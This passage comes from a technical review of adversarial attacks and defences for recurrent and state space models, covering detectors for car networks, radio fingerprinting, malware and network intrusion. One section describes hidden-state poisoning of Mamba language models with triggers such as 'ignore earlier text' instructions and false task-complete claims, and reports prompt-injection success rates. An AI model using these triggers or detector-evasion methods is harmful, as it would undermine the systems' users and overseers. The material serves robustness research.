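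Knowing the training data mattered less with DeepFool, a method that makes larger changes. On the fuzzy attack, DeepFool lowered the short LSTM's detection rate by 60 points with full knowledge, by 21 to 25 points with another predictor trained on the same data, and by 21 points with a short LSTM trained on different data.

The experiment lacks a baseline like Yuan and colleagues', which here would be a second short LSTM trained on the same data as the target from a new random start. The fall from 46 to 13 points on continuous change therefore combines the effects of losing the weights and losing the data, which cannot be separated without that baseline.

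### Inconsistent results on change to minimum

The change to minimum results seem to contradict the others, since an attacker using a short LSTM trained on different data did as much damage as one with full knowledge. The long LSTM shows the same pattern, with losses of 38 and 40 points, and so do the short GRU and the feed-forward detector. These figures do not fit Longari and colleagues' conclusion that sharing an architecture gives no noticeable advantage when the data differ. One possible explanation is that the substitute and the target were the same network in this part of the experiment.

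The figures for the same data are also doubtful. A substitute based on CANdito changed the messages so little that the average change rounds to zero, yet the four predictors' detection rates rose by 12 to 17 points. A baseline taken from different traffic is a more likely cause than the tiny changes themselves. If the short LSTM's true baseline is its rate after these changes, 67 per cent, then full knowledge lowered it by 49 points, the long LSTM substitute by 34 and the short GRU by 25. These reductions are close to those for continuous change.

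Other increases in detection are easier to explain. The feed-forward detector missed almost all replayed messages because each was genuine. Altering them made some look abnormal, and the detection rate rose from about zero to as much as 7 per cent. CANdito's detection rate for injection replay also rose by up to 4 percentage points when the attacker used DeepFool on a predictor. An attacker with the wrong substitute model may therefore do better by not altering the messages.

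These problems affect the averages that Longari and colleagues use to compare kinds of knowledge. With DeepFool, detection fell by an average of 30.9 points when the attacker had full knowledge, and by 10.4 points with either the same training data or different data. They conclude that having only the training data is close to having no information. But the average for different data includes pairs with the same architecture, which the average for the same data leaves out. It also includes the doubtful change-to-minimum results. In the individual comparisons, having the same data often helped the attacker.

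### Predictors and autoencoders

Knowing what a detector was trained to do may matter more to an attacker than knowing its cell type. On continuous change, altering messages to fool CANdito lowered its detection rate by 12 points but lowered the four predictors' rates by less than 1 point, although all five detectors are recurrent and had the same training data. However, the changes were very small and the attack stopped as soon as CANdito was fooled, so larger changes might have transferred better.

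In the other direction, a mismatch between models helped the attacker. Messages made on the long LSTM lowered CANdito's detection rate by 16 points, more than messages made on CANdito itself. On injection replay, messages made on the short LSTM lowered it by 21 points, compared with 13.5 for those made on CANdito.

Evading the detector did not always help the attacker. In some continuous-change sequences, L2 BIM returned the signal to nearly the value the car would have sent without the attack, so the detector raised no alarm but the attack had no effect.

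The second dataset, Car Hacking, contains real spoofed messages and gives less consistent results. Neither version of BIM reduced detection. DeepFool with a short LSTM lowered the detection of false engine-speed messages by 32 points with full knowledge and by 44 with different data. With the feed-forward substitute, using different data made no difference for engine-speed messages but completely stopped the evasion attack for false gear messages. Each spoofing attack involves only one type of message, whose signals are almost constant, so a small difference in a detector's threshold could determine the result.

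### From convolutional substitutes to recurrent targets

Nowroozi, Mekdad and colleagues (2021), in *Demystifying the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Networks*, report a much larger effect of architecture. They attacked convolutional networks trained to recognise botnet traffic or the domain names that malware generates. When they replaced the convolutional target with an LSTM, the transfer success rate of the Jacobian saliency map attack fell from 99.6 to 23.6 per cent, and that of the penalty method devised by Szegedy and colleagues fell from 63 to 0.1 per cent. They propose using an LSTM as a defence.

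The comparison is weaker than these figures suggest, because the two attacks were chosen for having already transferred. Transfer between the two convolutional networks was rare, even with the same training data. Of 35 attacks that succeeded on the substitute, only six fooled the other convolutional network more than half the time, and 24 fooled it less than 5 per cent of the time. Attacks selected for unusual success will probably do worse on any new target. A test on a third convolutional network would have shown how much of the drop was due to the LSTM.

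Nowroozi and colleagues also found almost no transfer between networks trained on different data. But the datasets were for different tasks, such as botnet traffic and domain names, so the result is little evidence about an attacker who has similar data for the same task.

In a study of radio signals, convolutional substitutes worked well against recurrent targets. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked classifiers that identify a transmitter from small flaws in its signal, using a universal perturbation, which is a single pattern added to every input. The targets distinguished ten devices, and a strong pattern made them attribute every signal to the same one. Signals from that device were still classified correctly, so the success rate could not go much above 90 per cent.

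| Pattern made on | Target | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | LSTM or GRU | 64.6–86.1% |
| LSTM or GRU | LSTM or GRU | 87.2–90.1% |
| LSTM or GRU | Convolutional | 49.4–87.1% |
| Convolutional | A different convolutional network | 52.3–57.4% |

The patterns made on convolutional networks worked better on recurrent networks than on another convolutional network, so a difference in architecture does not by itself prevent transfer. The recurrent networks may have been easier to fool. In a separate test over several days, Ma and colleagues used patterns with about 200 times as much power for the convolutional network as for the LSTM. They do not report how strong the patterns in the cross-architecture test were, but a pattern strong enough to fool a convolutional network might be far stronger than an LSTM can withstand.

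In this study, an attacker whose substitute had the target's architecture but was trained on separately recorded signals also did almost as well as one with full knowledge. However, the signals came from the same ten devices, with 36,000 packets from each, so the attacker's data were very similar to the target's. When the attacker used data from other devices, a substitute with the target's architecture still did better than one with a slightly different architecture. Even when both the devices and the architecture differed, the attack fooled a GRU more than 75 per cent of the time at a higher signal strength.

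Newer studies of network traffic also find that transfer depends on the attack and the target. In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026), PGD, the fast gradient sign method and DeepFool transferred best from a feed-forward substitute. In Nowroozi and colleagues' study, PGD and DeepFool never fooled a second network more than a third of the time. An attack that transfers best on one dataset may therefore transfer poorly on another.

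Some measured transfer also comes from inputs that could not occur in real traffic. *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that discarding invalid inputs reduced the severity of two common gradient attacks by more than 50 per cent on several types of convolutional detector.

### How the kinds of knowledge compare

Attacks usually weaken most when the attacker doesn't know the model's weights. Without them, attacks in the text study succeed much less often, and targeted speech attacks fail. The car study is consistent with this, although it never withholds the weights alone. The exceptions, such as CANdito, probably occurred because the attacks stopped too early or depended on unusual data.

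For text, knowledge of the input representation is the next most important. Tokenisation mattered more than architecture on both datasets and with both attacks, though the effect was large only with PWWS. There is no comparable test for signals or event logs.

Whether an attack is weakened more by not knowing the target's architecture or its training data depends on how far the attacker's versions differ from the target's. On car networks, using different data usually weakened the attack more than not knowing which of four similar predictors the target was, but a change from predictor to autoencoder could weaken it more than a change of data. On radio signals, using new recordings of the same devices barely weakened the attack. Results vary even more when a convolutional substitute is used against a recurrent target, from almost no success in one of Nowroozi and colleagues' tests to 86 per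 cent in Ma and colleagues' best case. Small differences between recurrent models, such as an extra layer or a GRU instead of an LSTM, generally weaken an attack less than a change of model family.

For most hyperparameters, there is no good measurement of how much a wrong guess weakens the attack. Yuan and colleagues varied the number of layers on its own, but not the number of units. Longari and colleagues changed both at once in their long LSTM. Ma and colleagues halved the units in one LSTM layer and saw no drop in the success rate, but it was already at its limit of about 90 per cent. Rosenberg and colleagues changed the window length, but their attack checked the target after every insertion and so could correct for a wrong guess.

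None of these studies isolates the effect of pooling, truncation, padding or where each window starts, or of the optimiser, learning rate, batch size or dropout. Pooling and window length may be the most important omissions, because an attacker who guesses either wrongly can end up changing the wrong steps.

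## How these attacks compare with attacks on feed-forward image models

An LSTM that classifies film reviews differs from a convolutional network that labels photographs in both design and data. Separating their effects on an attack requires changing one while keeping the other fixed. To alter text, an attacker has to search a dictionary whether the classifier is a convolutional network or an LSTM. Images allow the same tiny changes to pixel values even when the model is an RNN that processes them one pixel at a time.

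| Point | Feed-forward image model | Recurrent classifier | Main source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of input | pixel values | words, events or sensor readings | data |
| Length | usually a fixed grid | often varies, or depends on a window | both |
| Small change | a limit on each pixel | words replaced, calls added, or a limit on each reading | data |
| Gradients | similar number of layers from every pixel to the output | more steps from some inputs than from others | recurrence |
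| Visibility to people | texture hides small changes | a new word or a spike stands out | data |
| Transfer | depends on model family and training | also depends on reading direction, pooling and windows | both |
| Benchmarks | shared datasets, budgets and attacks | mostly chosen study by study | data and research history |

### Where recurrence makes a difference

Recurrence changes what an attacker gains from a longer input. A linear image classifier for colour pictures of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs. If every weight has size 0.01, an attacker who moves each input by ε in the most harmful direction moves the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × ε, or about 31ε. A larger picture with weights of the same size would allow a larger shift.

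In the one-unit network with w = 0.5 and u = 1, changing an input k steps before the end changes the last state by at most 0.5ᵏ times as much. If each input changes by at most ε, the last state changes by at most (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …)ε = 2ε, however long the sequence is. With w = 0.99 the limit is 100ε, so extra length helps the attacker more when the network has a longer memory.

The same repeated multiplication across time steps makes gradients vanish for early inputs, whereas gradients in a typical image classifier don't depend on position in this way. Turning a gradient into a word is also difficult, but that difficulty comes from the text rather than the network. The visibility of a perturbation also depends on the data, since a spike in a heartbeat recording looks the same to a doctor whether an LSTM or a convolutional network processes it.

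Transfer problems specific to sequence models are harder to separate from those shared with feed-forward networks. Only a sequence model has a reading direction for the attacker to guess, but mismatched tokenisation, which reduced the attacker's success most in Yuan and colleagues' text experiments, also affects convolutional networks.

### Benchmarks and a figure for scale

Image researchers can compare defences on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counts 186 hardened models on the leaderboard, across four combinations of dataset and perturbation budget. The studies of recurrent classifiers described so far mostly used their own datasets, budgets and attacks, so their results are hard to rank.

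Part of this gap is due to the data. A computer can check exactly whether an altered image stays within a limit on pixel values, but no formula decides whether a reworded review still means the same thing. Even for numerical series, the image tests cannot be used unchanged. Wang, Du and colleagues point out that some query-based attacks work only on images, including Square Attack, which is part of AutoAttack.

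Testing against a single weak attack can greatly overstate a model's robustness. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models*, Qi, Luo and colleagues (2024) trained several state space models, a recent kind of recurrent network, on handwritten digits altered by the repeated sign attack PGD. One of the models, S4, then correctly classified 99.92 per cent of test digits under a ten-step PGD attack, but only 0.26 per cent under AutoAttack. Its accuracy on unaltered digits was 53.26 per cent, well below its accuracy under PGD. Qi and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the attack used in training.

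The most robust model in Bunzel's survey correctly classifies 93.6 per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures without an attack and 75.28 per cent under AutoAttack. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and the attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255, about 3 per cent of its range. The 98 models in this category have an average robust accuracy of 53.44 per cent.

These percentages can't be meaningfully compared with, for example, the 97 per cent success rate of Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack on an LSTM. The image figures are accuracies of models trained to resist attack, while the LSTM had no defence and the 97 per cent counts only reviews that it had first classified correctly. The perturbation budgets aren't comparable either, because 8/255 of a pixel's range has no equivalent in replaced words.

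Comparing results from two image tasks can also be misleading. Deka and colleagues attacked an RNN that recognized handwritten digits, which are much easier to classify than photographs, and their attack looked only one step ahead.

### Predicting a person's reaction

A fairer comparison gives a recurrent and a feed-forward network the same task. *Adversarial Interaction Attack* (Koren, Ke and colleagues, 2021) does this with recordings of two people interacting, for example shaking hands or punching. Each network receives the positions of one person's 15 joints, frame by frame, and predicts how the other person will move. Both networks were originally designed to recognise actions, but here they output a sequence of positions.

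The recurrent network was DeepGRU, and the other was a temporal convolutional network (TCN), which applies filters to the current and earlier frames and has no hidden state. The attacker picked a reaction, such as a punch in response to an offered handshake, and ran 400 steps of PGD to push the prediction towards it. The attack altered only the depth coordinate of each joint, by at most ε, and penalised sudden jumps between frames.

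Koren and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the prediction was within a maximum distance of the target. To set that distance, they showed 82 people predictions made with six values of ε, and each person picked the smallest value at which the intended reaction was recognisable.

An attacker with full knowledge of the network could force almost any reaction from DeepGRU with an ε between 0.225 and 0.3. Attacking the TCN required an ε between 0.375 and 0.45. Depth values ranged from 0 to 7.8125, so these limits are about 3 to 4 per cent of the range for DeepGRU and 5 to 6 per cent for the TCN.

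The attacks transferred better from the TCN to DeepGRU than in the other direction. At the larger values of ε, movements altered to fool the TCN also fooled DeepGRU more than 80 per cent of the time for almost all target reactions. Movements altered to fool DeepGRU fooled the TCN only about 30 per cent of the time, whatever the value of ε.

The first result explains part of the imbalance, since fooling the TCN took larger changes than DeepGRU could withstand. But it does not explain why the reverse attack stayed near 30 per cent even at budgets that defeated the TCN when the attacker knew its weights. Koren and colleagues suspect that convolutional layers are more robust and that an attack on a GRU does not target the features these layers compute, but they did not test this.

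The result is weak evidence about recurrence in general. The dataset has only about 300 interactions, and the two networks differ in depth and size as well as in type. Koren and colleagues do not report how accurate each network was before the attack, or whether the gap persists after retraining. Results from other studies conflict on how well attacks transfer to recurrent networks. Ma and colleagues' radio patterns transferred well from convolutional to recurrent networks, but most of Nowroozi and colleagues' selected attacks became much weaker when the target was an LSTM.

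Comparisons of robustness between architectures can be misleading when the networks were trained differently. *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025) describes an experiment on images by Bai and colleagues, who compared a transformer with a convolutional network of similar capacity. Earlier work had found the transformer more robust to adversarial attack, but the difference disappeared when both networks were trained the same way.

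### An intrusion-detection comparison without recurrence

*Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) recommends convolutional networks over LSTMs for detecting attacks on connected devices. It compares them on 1.2 million traffic records, each with 30 features, in 12 classes. Its LSTM reads each record in a single time step, so the comparison does not test the effect of recurrence.

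With one step and a starting state of zero, the memory cell's equation reduces to

c(1) = f(1) × 0 + i(1) c̃(1) = i(1) c̃(1)

The forget gate f and all the recurrent weights multiply zero, which leaves a feed-forward layer with two multipliers, the input and output gates. The study's hypothesis that the forget gate filters out adversarial noise therefore cannot apply here.

The "convolutional" network is also misnamed, because all six of its layers are fully connected. The table gives the accuracy of both networks under white-box attacks.

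| Attack | Limit per feature | "Convolutional" network | "LSTM" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| Fast gradient sign | 0.01 | 95.5% | 85.0% |
| Fast gradient sign | 0.05 | 56.1% | 58.3% |
| Fast gradient sign | 0.1 | 49.5% | 51.3% |
| PGD | 0.01 | 85.4% | 68.6% |
| PGD | 0.05 | 45.3% | 49.0% |
| PGD | 0.1 | 28.7% | 29.6% |

The fully connected network is clearly ahead only at the smallest limit, and the LSTM is slightly ahead at the two larger ones. The networks also differed in learning rate and dropout, and only one used batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network during training. Any of these differences could explain the fully connected network's lead.

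The limits are smaller than the study suggests. It describes 0.01 as 1 per cent of a feature's range, but each feature had been divided by its standard deviation, so 0.01 is one hundredth of a standard deviation. The attack could also change features that cannot take fractional values in real traffic, such as the protocol number. The study acknowledges that some altered records may not match any possible traffic.

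Another of the study's measures, which it calls a CLEVER score, cannot be used to compare architectures because it is the same for every model. CLEVER is a method for estimating the smallest change that fools a network, but the study calculates its score as the average distance between records of the same class.

The accuracy of the third model, a random forest, fell from 99.98 to 26.8 per cent on records altered to fool the fully connected network. Benign traffic makes up 26.9 per cent of the test records, so the forest was probably labelling almost everything benign, which is what an intruder wants.

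### Random disturbances

A model can perform well on inputs with random noise and still fail under attack, because an attacker searches for the worst-case change to the input instead of making one at random.

In *Sensitivity Analysis of GRU, LSTM and Transformer Encoder*, Shrestha and Papadopoulos (2026) trained a GRU, an LSTM and a transformer to identify which driving system, if any, was controlling a car. The input was 32 time steps of 11 signals such as speed and steering angle. On clean data, the GRU had a macro-F1 (an F1 score that gives each class equal weight) of 0.92, the LSTM 0.90 and the transformer 0.93.

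The strongest combination of random noise and slow drift lowered the scores only to between 0.81 and 0.82. Timing errors, which shifted the continuous signals forwards or backwards, lowered the scores much further, to 0.50, 0.50 and 0.53 at their mildest and 0.44, 0.43 and 0.46 at their strongest. Since the transformer did almost as badly as the two recurrent networks, the weakness probably comes from the task and the data.

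The usual perturbation budgets can also rule out timing shifts that leave a signal looking almost the same to a person. If the readings 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 arrive one step late, they become 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. Two readings have changed by the full height of the spike, which would exceed a limit on the change per reading. An attacker who can delay messages on a car's network might find such a shift easier to make than a precise adjustment of every reading.

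Wang, Cai and colleagues also use random noise in the test they call an adversarial attack. Besides Mamba, they tested RWKV, a recurrent design intended as an alternative to the transformer. Noise on the last 32 of 1,024 pixels cut RWKV's accuracy from 47.4 to 15 per cent, while noise on the first 32 cut it only to 47 per cent. With noise on the last 96 pixels, Mamba's accuracy fell to 10 per cent, no better than guessing among ten classes, and the transformer's fell to 43 per cent. Noise on the first 96 pixels cut the transformer's accuracy to 37 per cent.

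In a second test, pixels from pictures of horses were pasted into other pictures. The recurrent models were much more likely to answer "horse" when the pasted pixels came last, while their position made little difference to the transformer. But the pasted pixels covered 25 or 47 per cent of each picture, and at 47 per cent "horse" is not clearly the wrong answer.

### Gradient attacks on state space models

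Qi and colleagues attacked five state space models, which read CIFAR-10 images as sequences of 1,024 pixels. One of them, Mega, also has an attention mechanism, which lets the network compare positions in the sequence directly. The table shows accuracy after ordinary training and after two forms of adversarial training, in which the model learns from altered inputs.

| Model | Attention | Ordinary training, no attack | Ordinary training, AutoAttack | PGD training, AutoAttack | TRADES training, AutoAttack |
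|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | no | 78.78% | 0.96% | 30.90% | 30.55% |
| DSS | no | 76.03% | 0.62% | 31.65% | 32.55% |
| S5 | no | 70.32% | 0.48% | 28.89% | 26.56% |
| Mamba | no | 72.59% | 0.43% | 33.07% | 29.87% |
| Mega | yes | 79.08% | 0.84% | 25.79% | 37.50% |

No model withstood AutoAttack after ordinary training, whether or not it used attention. Qi and colleagues note that convolutional networks behave similarly. A fixed-size state is therefore not needed to explain why these models fail when an attacker can adjust every pixel.

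They conclude that attention gives the best robustness after adversarial training. The results after TRADES training support this, but after PGD training, Mega, which uses attention, had the lowest accuracy of the five models under AutoAttack. The experiment didn't include a pure transformer, so it only compares recurrent models with and without attention.

These results are easier than most to compare with Bunzel's image figure, because the dataset, the attack and the limit per pixel are nearly the same. Mega's accuracy under attack was 37.5 per cent, about half the leaderboard's 75.28. But Qi and colleagues used small four-layer networks, and even without an attack Mega's accuracy after TRADES training was 71 per cent, compared with 93.6 for the image model. The gap therefore reflects differences in size and training as well as architecture.

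Qi and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why Mamba should be fragile. Mamba computes a step size Δ from each input. For one component of the state, with a fixed negative number a and an input weight b, the update is

h(t) = e^(Δa) h(t−1) + ((e^(Δa) − 1) b / a) x(t)

The factor in front of x(t) shrinks as Δ approaches zero. With a = −1 and b = 1, it is about 0.01 when Δ is 0.01 and about 0.001 when Δ is 0.001, so the input has less and less effect. Qi and colleagues argue that the factor grows without limit because the calculation divides by Δa, but e^(Δa) − 1 shrinks at the same rate as Δa. They measured a more than fortyfold growth of the attack's effect inside Mamba's recurrent layers after TRADES training, which therefore needs another explanation.

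Other evidence on newer designs is mixed. *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification* (2024) found VMamba, a version of Mamba for images, more robust to adversarial attack than transformers, though this robustness scaled poorly. *A Survey of RWKV* (2024) says RWKV's behaviour under attack is not yet well understood. Wang, Cai and colleagues list xLSTM, a recent extension of the LSTM, among designs whose memory decays at every step, but did not include it in their robustness tests.

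### Overwriting a fixed-size state

A different attack might exploit large values of Δ in Mamba's update. With a = −1 and Δ = 3, the factor e^(Δa) is 0.05, so one input erases 95 per cent of what the component held. Two such inputs leave 0.25 per cent. A transformer keeps a separate record of every earlier word in its context, so later words can reduce the attention those records receive but cannot delete them.

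In *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) tested whether an attacker can exploit this. They first searched for six text symbols that would wipe the state of Mamba's first layer, trying 1,000 random symbols at each position and keeping the best. After the strongest sequence, the state was almost the same whether or not other text had come before the sequence, with a cosine similarity of 0.997 (1 means the same direction). They call this a black-box search, although it requires access to the hidden state.

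Erasing the first layer's state was not enough to remove earlier information from the model. Most sequences from a more thorough search erased that state even more completely but did less damage than ordinary sentences written by hand. One reason may be that every layer has its own state, so later layers can still hold information that the first has lost. The damage correlated much more strongly with the size of the output of certain middle layers (−0.97 for one of them), though this result is based on only a handful of triggers.

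The main test used abstracts of 120 research papers. The model received one abstract, then a short trigger, then six unrelated abstracts, and finally true-or-false questions about the first abstract. Some of the seven triggers were instructions to ignore the earlier text, and others were false claims that the task was already complete. The attacker could write the triggers without access to the model. A score of 0 means guessing, and 1 means that every answer was right.

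| Model | Type | No trigger | With a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2.8b | state space | 0.242 | 0.017–0.200 |
| Pythia-2.8b | transformer | 0.033 | 0.004–0.138 |
| SmolLM3-3B | transformer, trained to follow instructions | 1.000 | 0.983–1.000 |
| Jamba-1.7-Mini | hybrid, trained to follow instructions | 1.000 | 0.992–1.000 |

Le Mercier and colleagues report that Mamba's score fell by 62 per cent on average. Its accuracy fell only from about 62 to about 55 per cent, because it was not far above guessing to begin with. The effect is still unlikely to be due to chance, since five of the seven triggers lowered accuracy significantly, by 5 to 8 percentage points, when they pooled their test settings.

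The comparison with transformers is less convincing. Pythia has the same size and training data as Mamba, but it performed close to chance even without a trigger, so a trigger could hardly make it worse. SmolLM3 performed better without a trigger and almost as well with one, but it also differs from Mamba in having had extra training. Le Mercier and colleagues say they know of no open Mamba model of similar size with such training.

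They also checked whether Mamba was just following an instruction to forget. A false statement that the earlier text had been "permanently deleted" lowered its accuracy by 7.5 points, and a similar statement that the text had been "permanently kept" lowered it by 5.4 points. Most of the effect therefore did not depend on the instruction to forget.

Jamba, a 52-billion-parameter model, combines Mamba layers, which make up seven eighths of it, with attention layers. None of the handwritten triggers affected it. Its score fell to zero after a trigger containing the end-of-text symbol, but so did Pythia's, so that failure is not specific to recurrence. Transformers trained to follow instructions resisted the same trigger.

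Le Mercier and colleagues also inserted a malicious instruction into the input and measured how often each model followed it. Adding a combination of triggers raised the success rate against Jamba from 0.49 to 0.74. The rate rose from 0.40 to 0.51 against Llama 3.1, a transformer with 8 billion parameters, and fell from 0.27 to 0.17 against the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. The researchers take this as evidence that Jamba's recurrent layers make it more vulnerable.

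When the triggers were tested separately, the false report of a completed task, which accounted for most of the effect on Mamba, multiplied the success rate by 1.46 against both Jamba and the larger Llama model. The combination failed on the larger Llama because it included an instruction to ignore earlier text, which by itself halved the success rate. The difference between the models may therefore come from how they respond to that instruction.

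The handwritten triggers had uneven effects on Mamba-2, a later version with a simpler update. When reminded to focus on the first abstract, the model scored 0.117 without a trigger and between 0.058 and 0.267 with one. A search aimed at Mamba-2 found triggers that reduced its score to zero, so its resistance to the handwritten triggers did not protect it from an attacker who adapted.

An attacker can overwrite information held in a fixed-size state, and pure Mamba models do lose information this way. It is still unclear whether this makes large hybrid models less secure than transformers.

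Older recurrent networks allow the same kind of erasure. If the forget gate of an LSTM stays at 0.1 for three steps, only a thousandth of the earlier content remains. An intruder who found traffic records with this effect could send them after the malicious ones, and a detector that uses only the last hidden state would retain little trace of the intrusion. Mean pooling would make this harder, because states from before the erasure would still contribute to the average. Le Mercier and colleagues did not test LSTMs or GRUs.

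## Defences and guarantees for recurrent models

Most defences work only against attackers who do not know about them or who use the same attack the defender tested. Mathematical proofs avoid this problem because they cover every change to the input within a stated limit, but so far they work only for small networks and small changes.

### Training on adversarial sequences

Adversarial training adds altered sequences, with their correct labels, to the training data. In its strict form, the defender chooses the weights θ to solve

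minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of max loss(x + z, y), subject to ‖z‖ ≤ ε

The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, so the defender has to repeat the attack as the weights change. When the inputs are numbers, each attack step requires one more forward and backward pass through the unfolded network. A search over words takes much longer. Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack takes 43.5 seconds per review, so altering 20,000 training reviews once would take about ten days.

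In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) rejected adversarial training because a slower search still fooled models that Ebrahimi and colleagues had trained against a fast approximate attack. As an alternative that needed less computation, Jia and colleagues added four randomly reworded copies of each film review to the training data. This raised an LSTM's accuracy under the genetic attack from 6.9 to 33.0 per cent. Random copies cover very little of what an attacker can try, since the median review had 10³¹ possible rewordings.

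Hartl, Bachl and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability and Adversarial Robustness for RNNs*, repeated the attack throughout training. Their network intrusion detector is an LSTM with three layers of 512 units that classifies a flow (the series of packets in one connection) after every packet. The attacker could lengthen or delay packets, but not shorten them or send them earlier, and in most cases controlled only one direction of the traffic. Despite these limits, a white-box attack disguised about 80 per cent of the malicious flows.

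To harden the detector, they alternated between retraining it and taking ten gradient steps to improve the adversarial flows against the retrained version. After a few passes through the data, the attack rarely worked on most types of flow, and the detector's accuracy was almost unchanged. The attacker in this test had the hardened network's weights, so the result does not depend on keeping them secret. But the same attack method produced both the training and test examples, and a different method might still succeed, as AutoAttack did against the state space model that Qi and colleagues had trained on PGD examples.

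### Noise on embeddings

A defender can avoid the slow search over words by perturbing the word embeddings instead. Training replaces each embedding e with e + r, where r is a gradient step no longer than ε. This makes the network resistant to small changes in each embedding, but replacing a word usually causes a large change. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the word at (0.4, −0.2) is 0.58 away from the candidate at (0.1, 0.3), so training with ε = 0.1 never reaches that candidate.

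Resistance to noise can even improve without any change in how the network treats words. Suppose training multiplies every embedding by 10 and divides the weights applied to them by 10. Every text still gets the same score, so every word replacement that fooled the network still does. But noise of length 0.1 added to the embeddings now has a tenth of its former effect. A defender can prevent this by fixing the scale of the embeddings, though the distance between words remains a problem.

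A larger ε would cover the replacements, but it could also cover words with other meanings and points that correspond to no word. Jia and colleagues found a similar problem when they considered giving all neighbouring words the same embedding. Chains of neighbours linked 19,122 of the 50,000 words into a single group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

### Six defences for a malware detector

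*Defense Methods Against Adversarial Examples for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2019) compared six defences on an LSTM that classifies windows of 140 system calls. The attacker could add up to 93 calls to each window.

- Sequence squeezing groups calls that have similar embeddings and replaces each call with a representative of its group, which reduces 314 types of call to 157. For example, the two Windows variants of a function that returns the user's name become one. The LSTM classifies both the original and the squeezed sequence, and the system raises an alarm if the scores differ by more than 0.18.
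- The nearest-neighbour defence finds the training sequence closest to the input and classifies that instead.
- Defense Sequence-GAN does the same with 400 artificial sequences, half of them from a network trained on benign programs and half from one trained on malware.
- An ensemble averages the scores of nine LSTMs. In one version, each LSTM reads a window that starts ten calls after the previous one's.
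- Adversarial signatures are runs of five calls that occur in known adversarial sequences but never in benign ones. A single match raises an alarm.
- Adversarial training replaced 14,000 malicious training sequences with altered versions.

The table gives the percentage of adversarial sequences that each defence stopped. The figures without a defence follow from the attacks' success rates.

| Defence | Attacker has weights, unaware of defence | Attacker uses substitute | Random insertions | Attacker has weights, aware of defence | Accuracy without attack |
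|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.01 | 77.03 | – | 91.81 |
| Sequence squeezing | 86.96 | 48.57 | 99.14 | 38.76 | 90.81 |
| Nearest neighbour | 88.78 | 56.12 | 40.56 | 11.68 | 87.85 |
| Defense Sequence-GAN | 50.49 | 57.38 | 97.35 | 13.18 | 64.55 |
| Ensemble, same window | 47.91 | 73.00 | 84.54 | 19.65 | 92.59 |
| Ensemble, shifted windows | 86.27 | 56.79 | 85.55 | 22.72 | 92.27 |
| Adversarial signatures | 75.36 | 75.38 | 99.78 | 11.65 | 91.81 |
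| Adversarial training | 48.32 | 12.39 | 99.09 | 11.16 | 91.81 |

Rosenberg and colleagues' headline claim is that their defences cut the attack's success rate from 99.9 to 15 per cent. This applies only to an attacker who has the model's weights and does not know about the defence. Such an attacker could also train a substitute model, so the lower of the protection figures for the two attacks is a fairer measure, which for sequence squeezing is 49 per cent rather than 87.

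Even sequence squeezing, the best defence, stopped only 39 per cent of attacks once the attacker knew about it. The attacker beat it by inserting only calls that squeezing leaves unchanged and attacking both the original and squeezed versions of the sequence. Rosenberg and colleagues counted an attack as failed if it had not succeeded after ten rounds, so an attacker allowed more rounds might have done better. To evade defences based on adversarial signatures, the attacker avoided any insertion that would create one.

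Adversarial training did badly against the substitute attack, even though that attack had produced half of the adversarial examples in the training set. Unlike Hartl and colleagues, Rosenberg and colleagues do not describe generating new examples against the retrained LSTM, which may explain why their results differ. The nearest-neighbour defence made random insertions more effective than with no defence, because a sequence with many added calls is often closest to a benign program.

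Some of the figures need caution because they vary less than those from separately trained networks normally would. Three ensembles with the same window but different training data stopped 47.91, 47.90 and 47.92 per cent of white-box attacks, and three with shifted windows stopped 86.27, 86.26 and 86.27 per cent. Rosenberg and colleagues also give the undefended LSTM's accuracy as 98.26 per cent elsewhere in the same paper. They used only part of the data because of hardware limits, which could account for the lower figure here.

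Sequence squeezing lowers accuracy by one percentage point and doubles the running time. The ensembles slightly improve accuracy but take nine times as long to train and run. Defense Sequence-GAN has an accuracy of 64.55 per cent, which makes it unusable. Some of its artificial sequences consisted of one call repeated throughout.

Rosenberg and colleagues argue that stopping 85 per cent of attacks is still valuable against an attacker who needs one particular program to get through. It is much less valuable against an attacker who has many programs and needs only one of them to succeed. If each program has an independent 15 per cent chance of getting through, the probability that at least one of ten does is about 80 per cent.

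### Removing features the attacker controls

Hartl and colleagues also retrained their LSTM without packet lengths and the times between packets, the only features their attacker could change. Knowing about this defence doesn't help an attacker, because changing those features no longer affects the output. When they removed the features only from packets travelling towards the victim, botnets could still evade detection, since a botnet's operator controls both ends of the connection.

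On one of Hartl and colleagues' two datasets, accuracy per flow fell from 99.7 to 99.3 per cent, which more than doubled the error rate. Accuracy per packet fell from 99.1 to 98 per cent when the features were removed in one direction, and to 96.7 per cent when they were removed in both. They infer that the missing features matter most in the first packets of a flow. The defence therefore weakens early detection, which was a main reason for using a recurrent network.

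Hartl and colleagues report complete resistance except for the botnets, but this result depends on what they assume an attacker can change. The retrained LSTM still uses the source port, which the sender of a connection can usually choose, and the destination port, which they found to be the most informative feature. They also did not let the attacker add packets. An attacker who can change the ports or add packets might still evade detection.

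### Filtering out inserted calls

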